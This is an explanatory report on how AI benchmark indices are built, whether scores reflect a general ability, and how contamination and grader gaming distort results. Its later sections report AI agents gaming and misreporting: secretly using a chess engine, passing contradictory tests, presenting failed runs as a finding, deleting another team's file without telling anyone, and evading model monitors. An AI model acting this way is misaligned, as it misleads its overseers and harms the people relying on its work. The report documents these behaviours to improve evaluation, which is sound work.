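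$$I=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released in October 2026, uses nine benchmarks across four categories. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each get a quarter of the weight.

| Benchmark | Task | Graded by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business documents for long projects | Mainly model judges | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | Checks on the final result | 5% |
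| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | Model judge with a rubric | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | Tests and a model judge | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computing tasks | Tests | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | Tests | 15% |
| CritPt v2 | Difficult physics problems | Answer key | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | Answer key | 15% |
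| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | Answer key | 10% |

Answer keys therefore account for only 35% of the index, tests and other automatic checks for 30%, and benchmarks that use model judges for the remaining 35%. The biases of model judges can affect even a general index like this one.

A model that improves by 10 points on HLE-Diamond gains one point on the index. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 becomes 50%, which adds 7.5 points to the index.

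How much a benchmark affects the ranking depends on both its weight and how much the models' scores on it differ. If all the leading models score within 2 points of each other on a benchmark with a weight of 15%, it can separate their overall scores by only 0.3 points. A benchmark with a weight of 5% on which they differ by 40 points can separate them by 2 points.

Artificial Analysis often revises its Intelligence Index, so scores are only comparable within the same version. Version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as VentureBeat reported. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agent tasks, and in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grading models, which raised scores slightly. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the index and GPT-6.2 Astra was second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59, according to Artificial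 Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Opus 5, which Opus 5.5 replaced, had scored 63 in August, but Artificial Analysis changed the benchmarks in between, so the lower score doesn't mean that the newer model is worse.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a statistical model instead of fixed weights. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

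$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Epoch AI predicts a model's score on a benchmark with the same curve that Chatbot Arena uses for its ratings, with the benchmark in place of the opposing model. When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its predicted score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as ability increases. Epoch AI then chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

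Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and another has a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.1. On the easier benchmark, the exponent for a model with an ability of 140 is −0.1 × (140 − 130) = −1, so the predicted score is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%.

| Model's ability | Easier benchmark (130) | Harder benchmark (160) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |

If the first model's developer published only its score on the easier benchmark, and the second's published only its score on the harder one, a buyer would see 73% and 27%, and averaging the available scores would put the weaker model far ahead. The statistical model ranks the two correctly if enough other models have taken both benchmarks to show that one is harder. A weighted average avoids the problem only if every model takes every test, which is why Artificial Analysis runs all nine itself.

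The curve also treats differences near the top of a benchmark as more significant. To find a model's ability from a single score, the formula becomes

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s_{mb}}{1-s_{mb}}$$

On the easier benchmark, going from 50% to 52% raises the estimated ability by 0.8 points, while going from 95% to 97% raises it by 5.3. The larger increase makes sense if the last few questions are the hardest. But if the answer key is wrong on those questions, the estimate will be badly off unless the model has also taken harder benchmarks.

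A weighted average is easier to understand than Epoch AI's method, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them. Epoch AI's method can compare models from different years that have few tests in common, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If one model is much better at coding and another at physics, the formula treats those differences as noise.

### Choosing a model and checking its work

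These benchmarks are useful mainly because they make models comparable. An evaluator can give every model the same problems under the same conditions. The benchmarks can also cover far more material than one person could, and AA-Omniscience alone has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. Once the answer key exists, grading another model costs very little, but running the model can be expensive. Each of ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

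Someone who wants a function to merge date ranges should preferably choose a model by its coding and writing scores rather than an overall index, and would still have to check the function and explanation it writes. Even AA-Briefcase, whose judges read long, open-ended documents, measures only answers to its own 91 tasks.

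## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability

Someone who picks a model by its place on a general index is assuming that a high score carries over to tasks outside the index. The argument behind this assumption has four steps:

1. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.
2. A single statistical factor accounts for most of the differences between models' scores.
3. That factor is a general ability.
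4. A model with more of this ability will do better on tasks that nobody has tested.

Anyone with the scores can check the correlations between them. It is harder to show that the correlations come from one general ability, or that this ability extends to tasks like writing a clear explanation of merge_ranges.

### How factor analysis works

Suppose evaluators give four tests to several hundred models and find these correlations, where 1 means that scores on two tests rise together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

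| | Maths | Science | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Science | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Coding | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Writing | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive. The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904, and proposed that a single variable, general intelligence, was behind it. Factor analysis works backwards from the table to such a variable. In the simplest version, each model $m$ has one value $F_m$ of the general factor, and its score on test $j$, in standard deviations from the average, is

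$$z_{mj} = \lambda_j F_m + e_{mj}$$

The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and $e_{mj}$ is everything else, such as luck and skills that only this test needs. If only the factor connects the tests, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for maths, 0.8 for science, 0.7 for coding and 0.6 for writing reproduce the whole table. For example, the correlation between maths and science is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

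Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for maths and 36% for writing. The average over the four tests is 58%, which studies report as the variance explained.

Four loadings have to account for six correlations, so a single factor can fail to fit the data. If coding and writing correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.42, no four loadings would fit the table exactly. The analyst might then add a second factor for whatever else coding and writing share.

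Some studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most total variance. This sum, called the first component, usually resembles the general factor, but it also includes some of the variance specific to each test, so it explains a higher percentage of the variance than the general factor does. For the table above, it explains 67%.

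### How much one factor explains

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and subject knowledge. They also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimates that the general factor accounts for about 66% of the variance in scores. In people, the figure is 40–50%, according to Ilić and Gignac.

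Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor behind ten popular benchmarks. It accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, had instead found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Their data covered only 29 models, and the number of factors also depends on the tests and on the rule for when to stop adding factors. Haznitrama and colleagues used a strict rule called parallel analysis. The analyst shuffles each test's scores among the models, which destroys any real correlation, and keeps only the factors that are larger than those in the shuffled data.

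The general factor explains less when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers benchmarks ranging from advanced mathematics to understanding videos and operating a computer, and the first component captures only about half the variance in scores. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

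### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval, two sets of mathematics problems and a set of hard science questions. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

Some of this pattern comes from progress over time, since older models are worse at nearly everything. To remove that effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%, so most of the pattern remained. A model that is better than expected for its age on one benchmark tends to be better on the others too.

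Krakauer then analysed each period separately, using four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer concludes that the general factor peaked when every developer was building larger versions of essentially the same model, then declined as developers began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

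The final 64% is weak evidence for this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle in 20. With four models, a figure this high would occur by chance even more often.

The drop from 92% to 80% could also have a simpler cause, because correlations shrink when the models in a sample are closer together in ability. If general ability contributes nine times as much variance to each test as everything else does, any two tests have a correlation of 9/10, and the first component of four tests accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.9)/4, or 92%, of the variance. Halving the spread in ability cuts its variance to a quarter, from 9 to 2.25. The correlation becomes 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, and the first component's share falls to 77%, although the models are no more specialised than before. Something like this may have happened, since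 the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods and left less room for good models to differ.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a trade-off between skills. But the first component is nearly the average of the five scores. After subtracting a model's average from its scores, the five remainders must add up to about zero, so if one is positive, others have to be negative. Five such remainders have an average correlation of about −0.25 even if they are pure noise.

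After the subtraction, scores on competition mathematics and hard science questions still correlated at 0.59, and scores on school arithmetic and HumanEval at 0.53. This suggests a difference between difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work. However, parallel analysis didn't confirm a second factor in any of the seven datasets that Krakauer tested.

The most striking exception to the general pattern is the correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, which tests coding, and MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge. But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between −0.64 and 0.69. MMLU-Pro is also fairly new, so the models tested on it are mostly recent. These models probably differ little on an easy test like HumanEval, which would tend to lower the correlation.

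### Model size as a rival explanation

Factor analysis can show that one variable would explain the scores, but it can't identify the variable. Suppose there is no general ability, and the four tests in the first table have only one thing in common, which is that larger models do better on them. If model size correlates 0.9 with maths, 0.8 with science, 0.7 with coding and 0.6 with writing, the table would be exactly the same.

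Model size is a plausible explanation for the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found that language models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the general factors in earlier studies often reflect little besides size. It proposes a statistical model in which size affects several separate abilities, and those abilities, together with measurement error, determine the scores. On results from a public leaderboard, this statistical model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis, and the single dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method that uses size but ignores measurement error.

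A defender of general ability can reply that size may produce it. Training makes runners fitter, but fitness is not just another name for hours of training. Comparing models of the same size would settle the question. If they still differ in general ability, those that are better at maths should also tend to be better at writing. Researchers can do this with open models, but many companies keep the size of their leading models secret. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models.

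### Training, related models and overlapping tests

Developers may also improve many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which models have one underlying ability and raising it improves them at everything, and a "contingent" world, in which models have many unrelated abilities that each take separate work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Shared training data could have a similar effect, since a model that has learned more from the same web text will know more law and chemistry without being better at solving new problems.

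These explanations lead to different predictions for untested tasks. In the deep world, a better model should be better even at an unusual task that its developer never considered. In the contingent world, it would be better only if the developer had happened to train it on something similar.

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data. Models that score high on this component are good at tasks such as operating a computer, but worse at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics than their general level would suggest. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that hadn't also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

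Epoch AI calls this only a bit of evidence, because the component was borderline significant. Many scores were also missing. Epoch AI estimated each from the five most similar models, which may have made models from the same company look more alike than they are.

Another problem is that many models are closely related. If a sample contains 50 versions of a strong model and 50 versions of a weak one, every pair of tests will have a correlation close to 1, although the sample contains only two distinct models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face and cut them to 591, partly by removing models with similar names and the same number of parameters. The results were much the same for larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models. But filtering by name can miss related models, because developers can give unrelated names to two models that they built from the same one.

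Tests can also overlap in the skills they require. A physics exam requires mathematics, and many benchmarks require answering multiple-choice questions. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that overlap alone can produce positive correlations. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. A factor analyst would find a strong general factor even though no single ability underlies all the tests.

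Benchmarks may miss abilities outside this overlap. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models an image version of a pattern-puzzle test, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. They tested at most ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher, but the average was clearly a poor guide to those models' puzzle scores.

Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If no model in a sample could remember anything from one day to the next, they would all score zero on a memory test, and scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. The general factor could account for 90% of the differences between the models and still not reflect this weakness.

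### Predicting open-ended work

Epoch AI's rank correlations, which roughly indicate how well scores on one benchmark predict scores on another, had a median of 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on the second about 77% of the time. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from very different years raises the correlation, since a model from 2019 will score below a current one on almost any test. The prediction is less reliable for two current models with similar scores.

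The model with the higher overall score can also be the weaker one for a particular kind of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its own field.

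Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its own employees' work, most of which is much more open-ended than a benchmark question. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the version of this test published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

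In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the work unaided. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from, but produced a chart with too much information.

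In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index, but when people graded their work, Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

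If the index measured a general ability that determined how well models do this work, the two models should have scored about the same. Chance is one possible explanation for the difference. If a test has 11 tasks, as in October, and the gap between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, the average gap is uncertain by about 17 points in either direction. A 17-point lead would then be barely distinguishable from chance.

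Alternatively, Fable may be better at this kind of work in a way the index doesn't capture. Epoch AI's second component would support this, since Claude models did unusually well on tasks that involve using a computer over many steps. But that analysis covered much older models.

The tasks also represent the work of a single research organisation, which wrote the standards and judged the results. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Leaving out tasks that models can already do makes the models look less useful than they are, and this omission counted against Fable in particular.

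Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on a different benchmark, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering. A company choosing between the two models would learn more from trying both on a dozen of its own tasks than from their nearly equal scores on a general index.

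## Memorised answers and gamed graders

A model can score well without having the ability people think the score measures. It may have seen the answer in training, or it may satisfy the grader without doing the task. Suppose a model produces a merge_ranges function that passes every test. If the model remembered the function from training, the function works, but the model may still fail on a problem it hasn't seen. If the model wrote the function to give the right results only for the tested ranges, the function will fail when a user enters other ranges.

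### Hard cases

When it isn't obvious whether a model has shown the ability being tested, it helps to ask whether the same approach would work on a new task of the kind the benchmark represents.

Practice on similar problems is a borderline case. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on easy programming-contest problems with their scores on HumanEval, graded with EvalPlus's larger set of tests. Base models and companies' closed models did about equally well on both. Many open models with further training did well only on HumanEval. One small DeepSeek model solved 60% of the HumanEval problems but 26% of the contest problems. It may not have memorised any of HumanEval's solutions, since practice on many similar short exercises could have the same effect. In that case, 60% would be a fair estimate of how well it writes short functions, but not of how well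 it programs in general.

A model that meets a hidden requirement, such as pylint's get_annotation, may be using skill or memory, and only skill would carry over to another project. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while solving this task, recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter was added around Django 4.1. The task uses the project's code from before that release, so the model was recalling a later version, which wouldn't exist yet for a new request.

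Sometimes the instructions leave open what counts as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had GPT-6 Astra play chess against a strong program, with a prompt that called this a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then defined the model's own ability as what it can work out for itself, and the model didn't use the engine in any of five further games. Whether the model cheated in the first 20 games depends on whether its tools are part of its ability, though its failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse.

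### Detecting memorised answers

A developer can search a model's training data for the test questions, but may miss reworded copies. Outsiders rarely have the data, so they check whether the model can recite the answers.

OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the ID, the description, the original fix and the tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different prompts. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions, and OpenAI manually reviewed the examples it published.

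All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini returned the corrected line of code and its line number. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word. Given a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, GPT-5.2 said that the fix checks both the username and the password. Any programmer could guess the username check from the hint, but the hint didn't mention the password. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could reproduce, so the result shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds to the models' scores.

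Evaluators can estimate how much memorised answers affect scores by comparing old problems with new ones. LiveCodeBench takes problems from three contest websites and records their publication dates. If a model's score drops sharply for problems published after its training data ends, it has probably seen some of the earlier ones. Jain and colleagues used 612 problems from May 2023 to August 2024. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the May 2023 problems from LeetCode, one of the three sites, but almost none of those from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released the model. GPT-4o's score also fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after its official training cutoff in November 2023.

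Scores on LeetCode problems fell at different times for different models, and hardly changed for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large. If the problems had become harder, every model's score should have fallen at the same time. Scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, were fairly stable for all the models, so contamination on one site doesn't imply contamination on another.

Smaller drops are harder to interpret. Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. If about half of the 612 problems fell in each period, chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points.

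### Private and newly written questions

Evaluators can keep their questions secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, uses private questions to keep them out of training data. OpenAI also recommends privately written benchmarks, such as its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

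Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tests like those they found in SWE-Bench Pro. To test another company's model, an evaluator usually has to send that company the questions, and the company could then train on them. An easier precaution is to publish the questions behind a password, or with a canary string, an unusual piece of text that lets developers find the questions and remove them from their training data. This works only if every developer cooperates.

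Newly written questions can be public, because models that have finished training can't have learned from them. But only a small number are available at any time. LiveCodeBench gained about 38 problems a month, so a model whose training data ended three months earlier would have about 115 unseen problems. A score near 50% on those problems would have a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with 4 points for the full set. The next generation of models may have trained on them, so someone has to keep writing more. LiveCodeBench avoids this work by using problems written for contest sites, but this limits it to contest problems.

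New questions don't help if an agent can look up the answers during the test. NIST calls this solution contamination, and defines it as using information that the evaluators didn't intend the agent to have and that wouldn't be available in the situation the test imitates. Evaluators can prevent it by blocking the agent's access to that information.

### How often models game graders

In its test for cheating, Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. For example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. The results for 20 models,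 published in December 2026, range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

This definition covers harm to other people as well as inflated scores, so Gemini's 62.8% isn't the share of its benchmark passes that are false. The order of the best models is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) defined cheating more narrowly. They altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the tasks' descriptions. For merge_ranges, an altered test might expect 1–5 March and 4–9 March to become 1–8 March. A correct function would fail this test, so they counted every pass as cheating. They told the models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

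GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, but only 2.9% of the contest problems altered in the same way. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on contest problems whose tests contradicted each other. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting it flag the task for a person to review cut the rate from 54% to 9%, though this option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. No honest solution could pass these altered tasks, so models may cheat less often on ordinary ones.

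Measuring how much cheating raises ordinary scores requires examining the passes, as *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) did for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Explicit warnings reduced cheating overall but didn't eliminate it, and four of the models cheated more when warned.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the solution doesn't reflect the ability the task is supposed to test. They count it as a violation only if there is also evidence that the agent knowingly exploited the evaluation or misrepresented its work, in a way that could affect the grade. For example, one agent wrote all the tests it was asked for but put them in the wrong file. The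 grader should have detected this, so the pass was unearned, but it wasn't a violation because the agent hadn't tried to deceive anyone.

Luo and colleagues checked models' passing attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks for violations. Among the compared tasks that each model passed, the share with a violation in at least one passing attempt was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the decrease came from models copying existing solutions less often. The researchers don't conclude that the newer models are more honest, because access to those solutions may have differed between the tests.

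### Goodhart's law

Developers also use graders in training, to make a model more likely to produce the kinds of output the grader accepts. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

Suppose that out of 100 explanations of merge_ranges, the judge accepts 30 good ones and 10 faulty ones and rejects the other 60, which are also faulty. The model scores 40%. If training eliminates the rejected kinds of explanation and keeps the accepted ones in the same proportions, the score rises to 100%, with 75 good explanations and 25 faulty ones. The model has improved, but its score is now 25 points too high instead of 10. On a harder task, the judge might accept one good explanation in 100 and four faulty ones. The same training again raises the score to 100%, but 80% of the explanations are now faulty. A developer who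 sees only the scores can't tell these two results apart.

Something similar can happen without training, when an agent keeps revising its work until it passes the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the task descriptions required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's scores on the hidden tests were about 43 to 48 points lower. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap.

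Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure reward hacking, the usual term for gaming a grader. An unintentional mistake can also widen the gap, because features that work separately may fail together. In both cases, the program will work less well for a user than its results on the visible tests suggest.

Graders are easier to game when a model can see how they work. Luo and colleagues cite a METR study in which OpenAI's o3 gamed the grader in 30.4% of its attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see the scoring function in the first set. Models also seem to game graders more when tasks are vague. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found far more gaming on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones, though it included only nine ambiguous problems.

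Model judges can be gamed because they reward qualities other than correctness. If a judge gives higher scores to padded answers and Markdown, a model trained on its verdicts can raise its score by changing its style. A search system can also score well by copying the judge's own ratings. Answer keys are harder to game if the model can't access them, but short answers are easy to memorise.

### Reading the transcripts

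Evaluators can catch gaming by reading transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did. Kouremetis and Luo and colleagues identified cheating this way. But at ten minutes per transcript, a person would need 635 hours to read all 3,810 in Luo and colleagues' audit.

Models can do most of the reading, but they miss some cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, where agents could pass only by cheating, model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. They sometimes accepted an agent's plausible excuse. If 20 of 100 passes involve cheating and a monitor catches 10 of those, discarding the 10 leaves 90 passes, of which 10 (11%) still involve cheating.

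UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore treats its monitor's results as lower bounds. NIST had people check every case its tool flagged, which removes false positives but doesn't find the cases the tool missed.

People don't always agree either. In Luo and colleagues' study, two researchers independently labelled 39 passes as earned or unearned. They agreed on 34, but kappa was only 0.25, partly because most passes fell into the same category. The same researcher was stricter in all five disagreements.

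*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software to detect when an agent takes one, so detection doesn't depend on a reader's judgment. This measures how often models take the planted shortcuts, but it can't show which passes on an existing benchmark were achieved without cheating.

Catching one cheat doesn't always prevent another. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-Bench Pro task where a repair blocked an agent's route to protected material but left a second copy on the computer. An agent read that copy in one of seven new attempts, so evaluators need to run and audit new attempts after each repair. Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat.

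Transcripts are less useful for detecting memorised answers. OpenAI could see that GPT-5.2 had memorised edit_only because it appeared in the model's reasoning, but a model can also reproduce a memorised solution without any mention of its source in the transcript.
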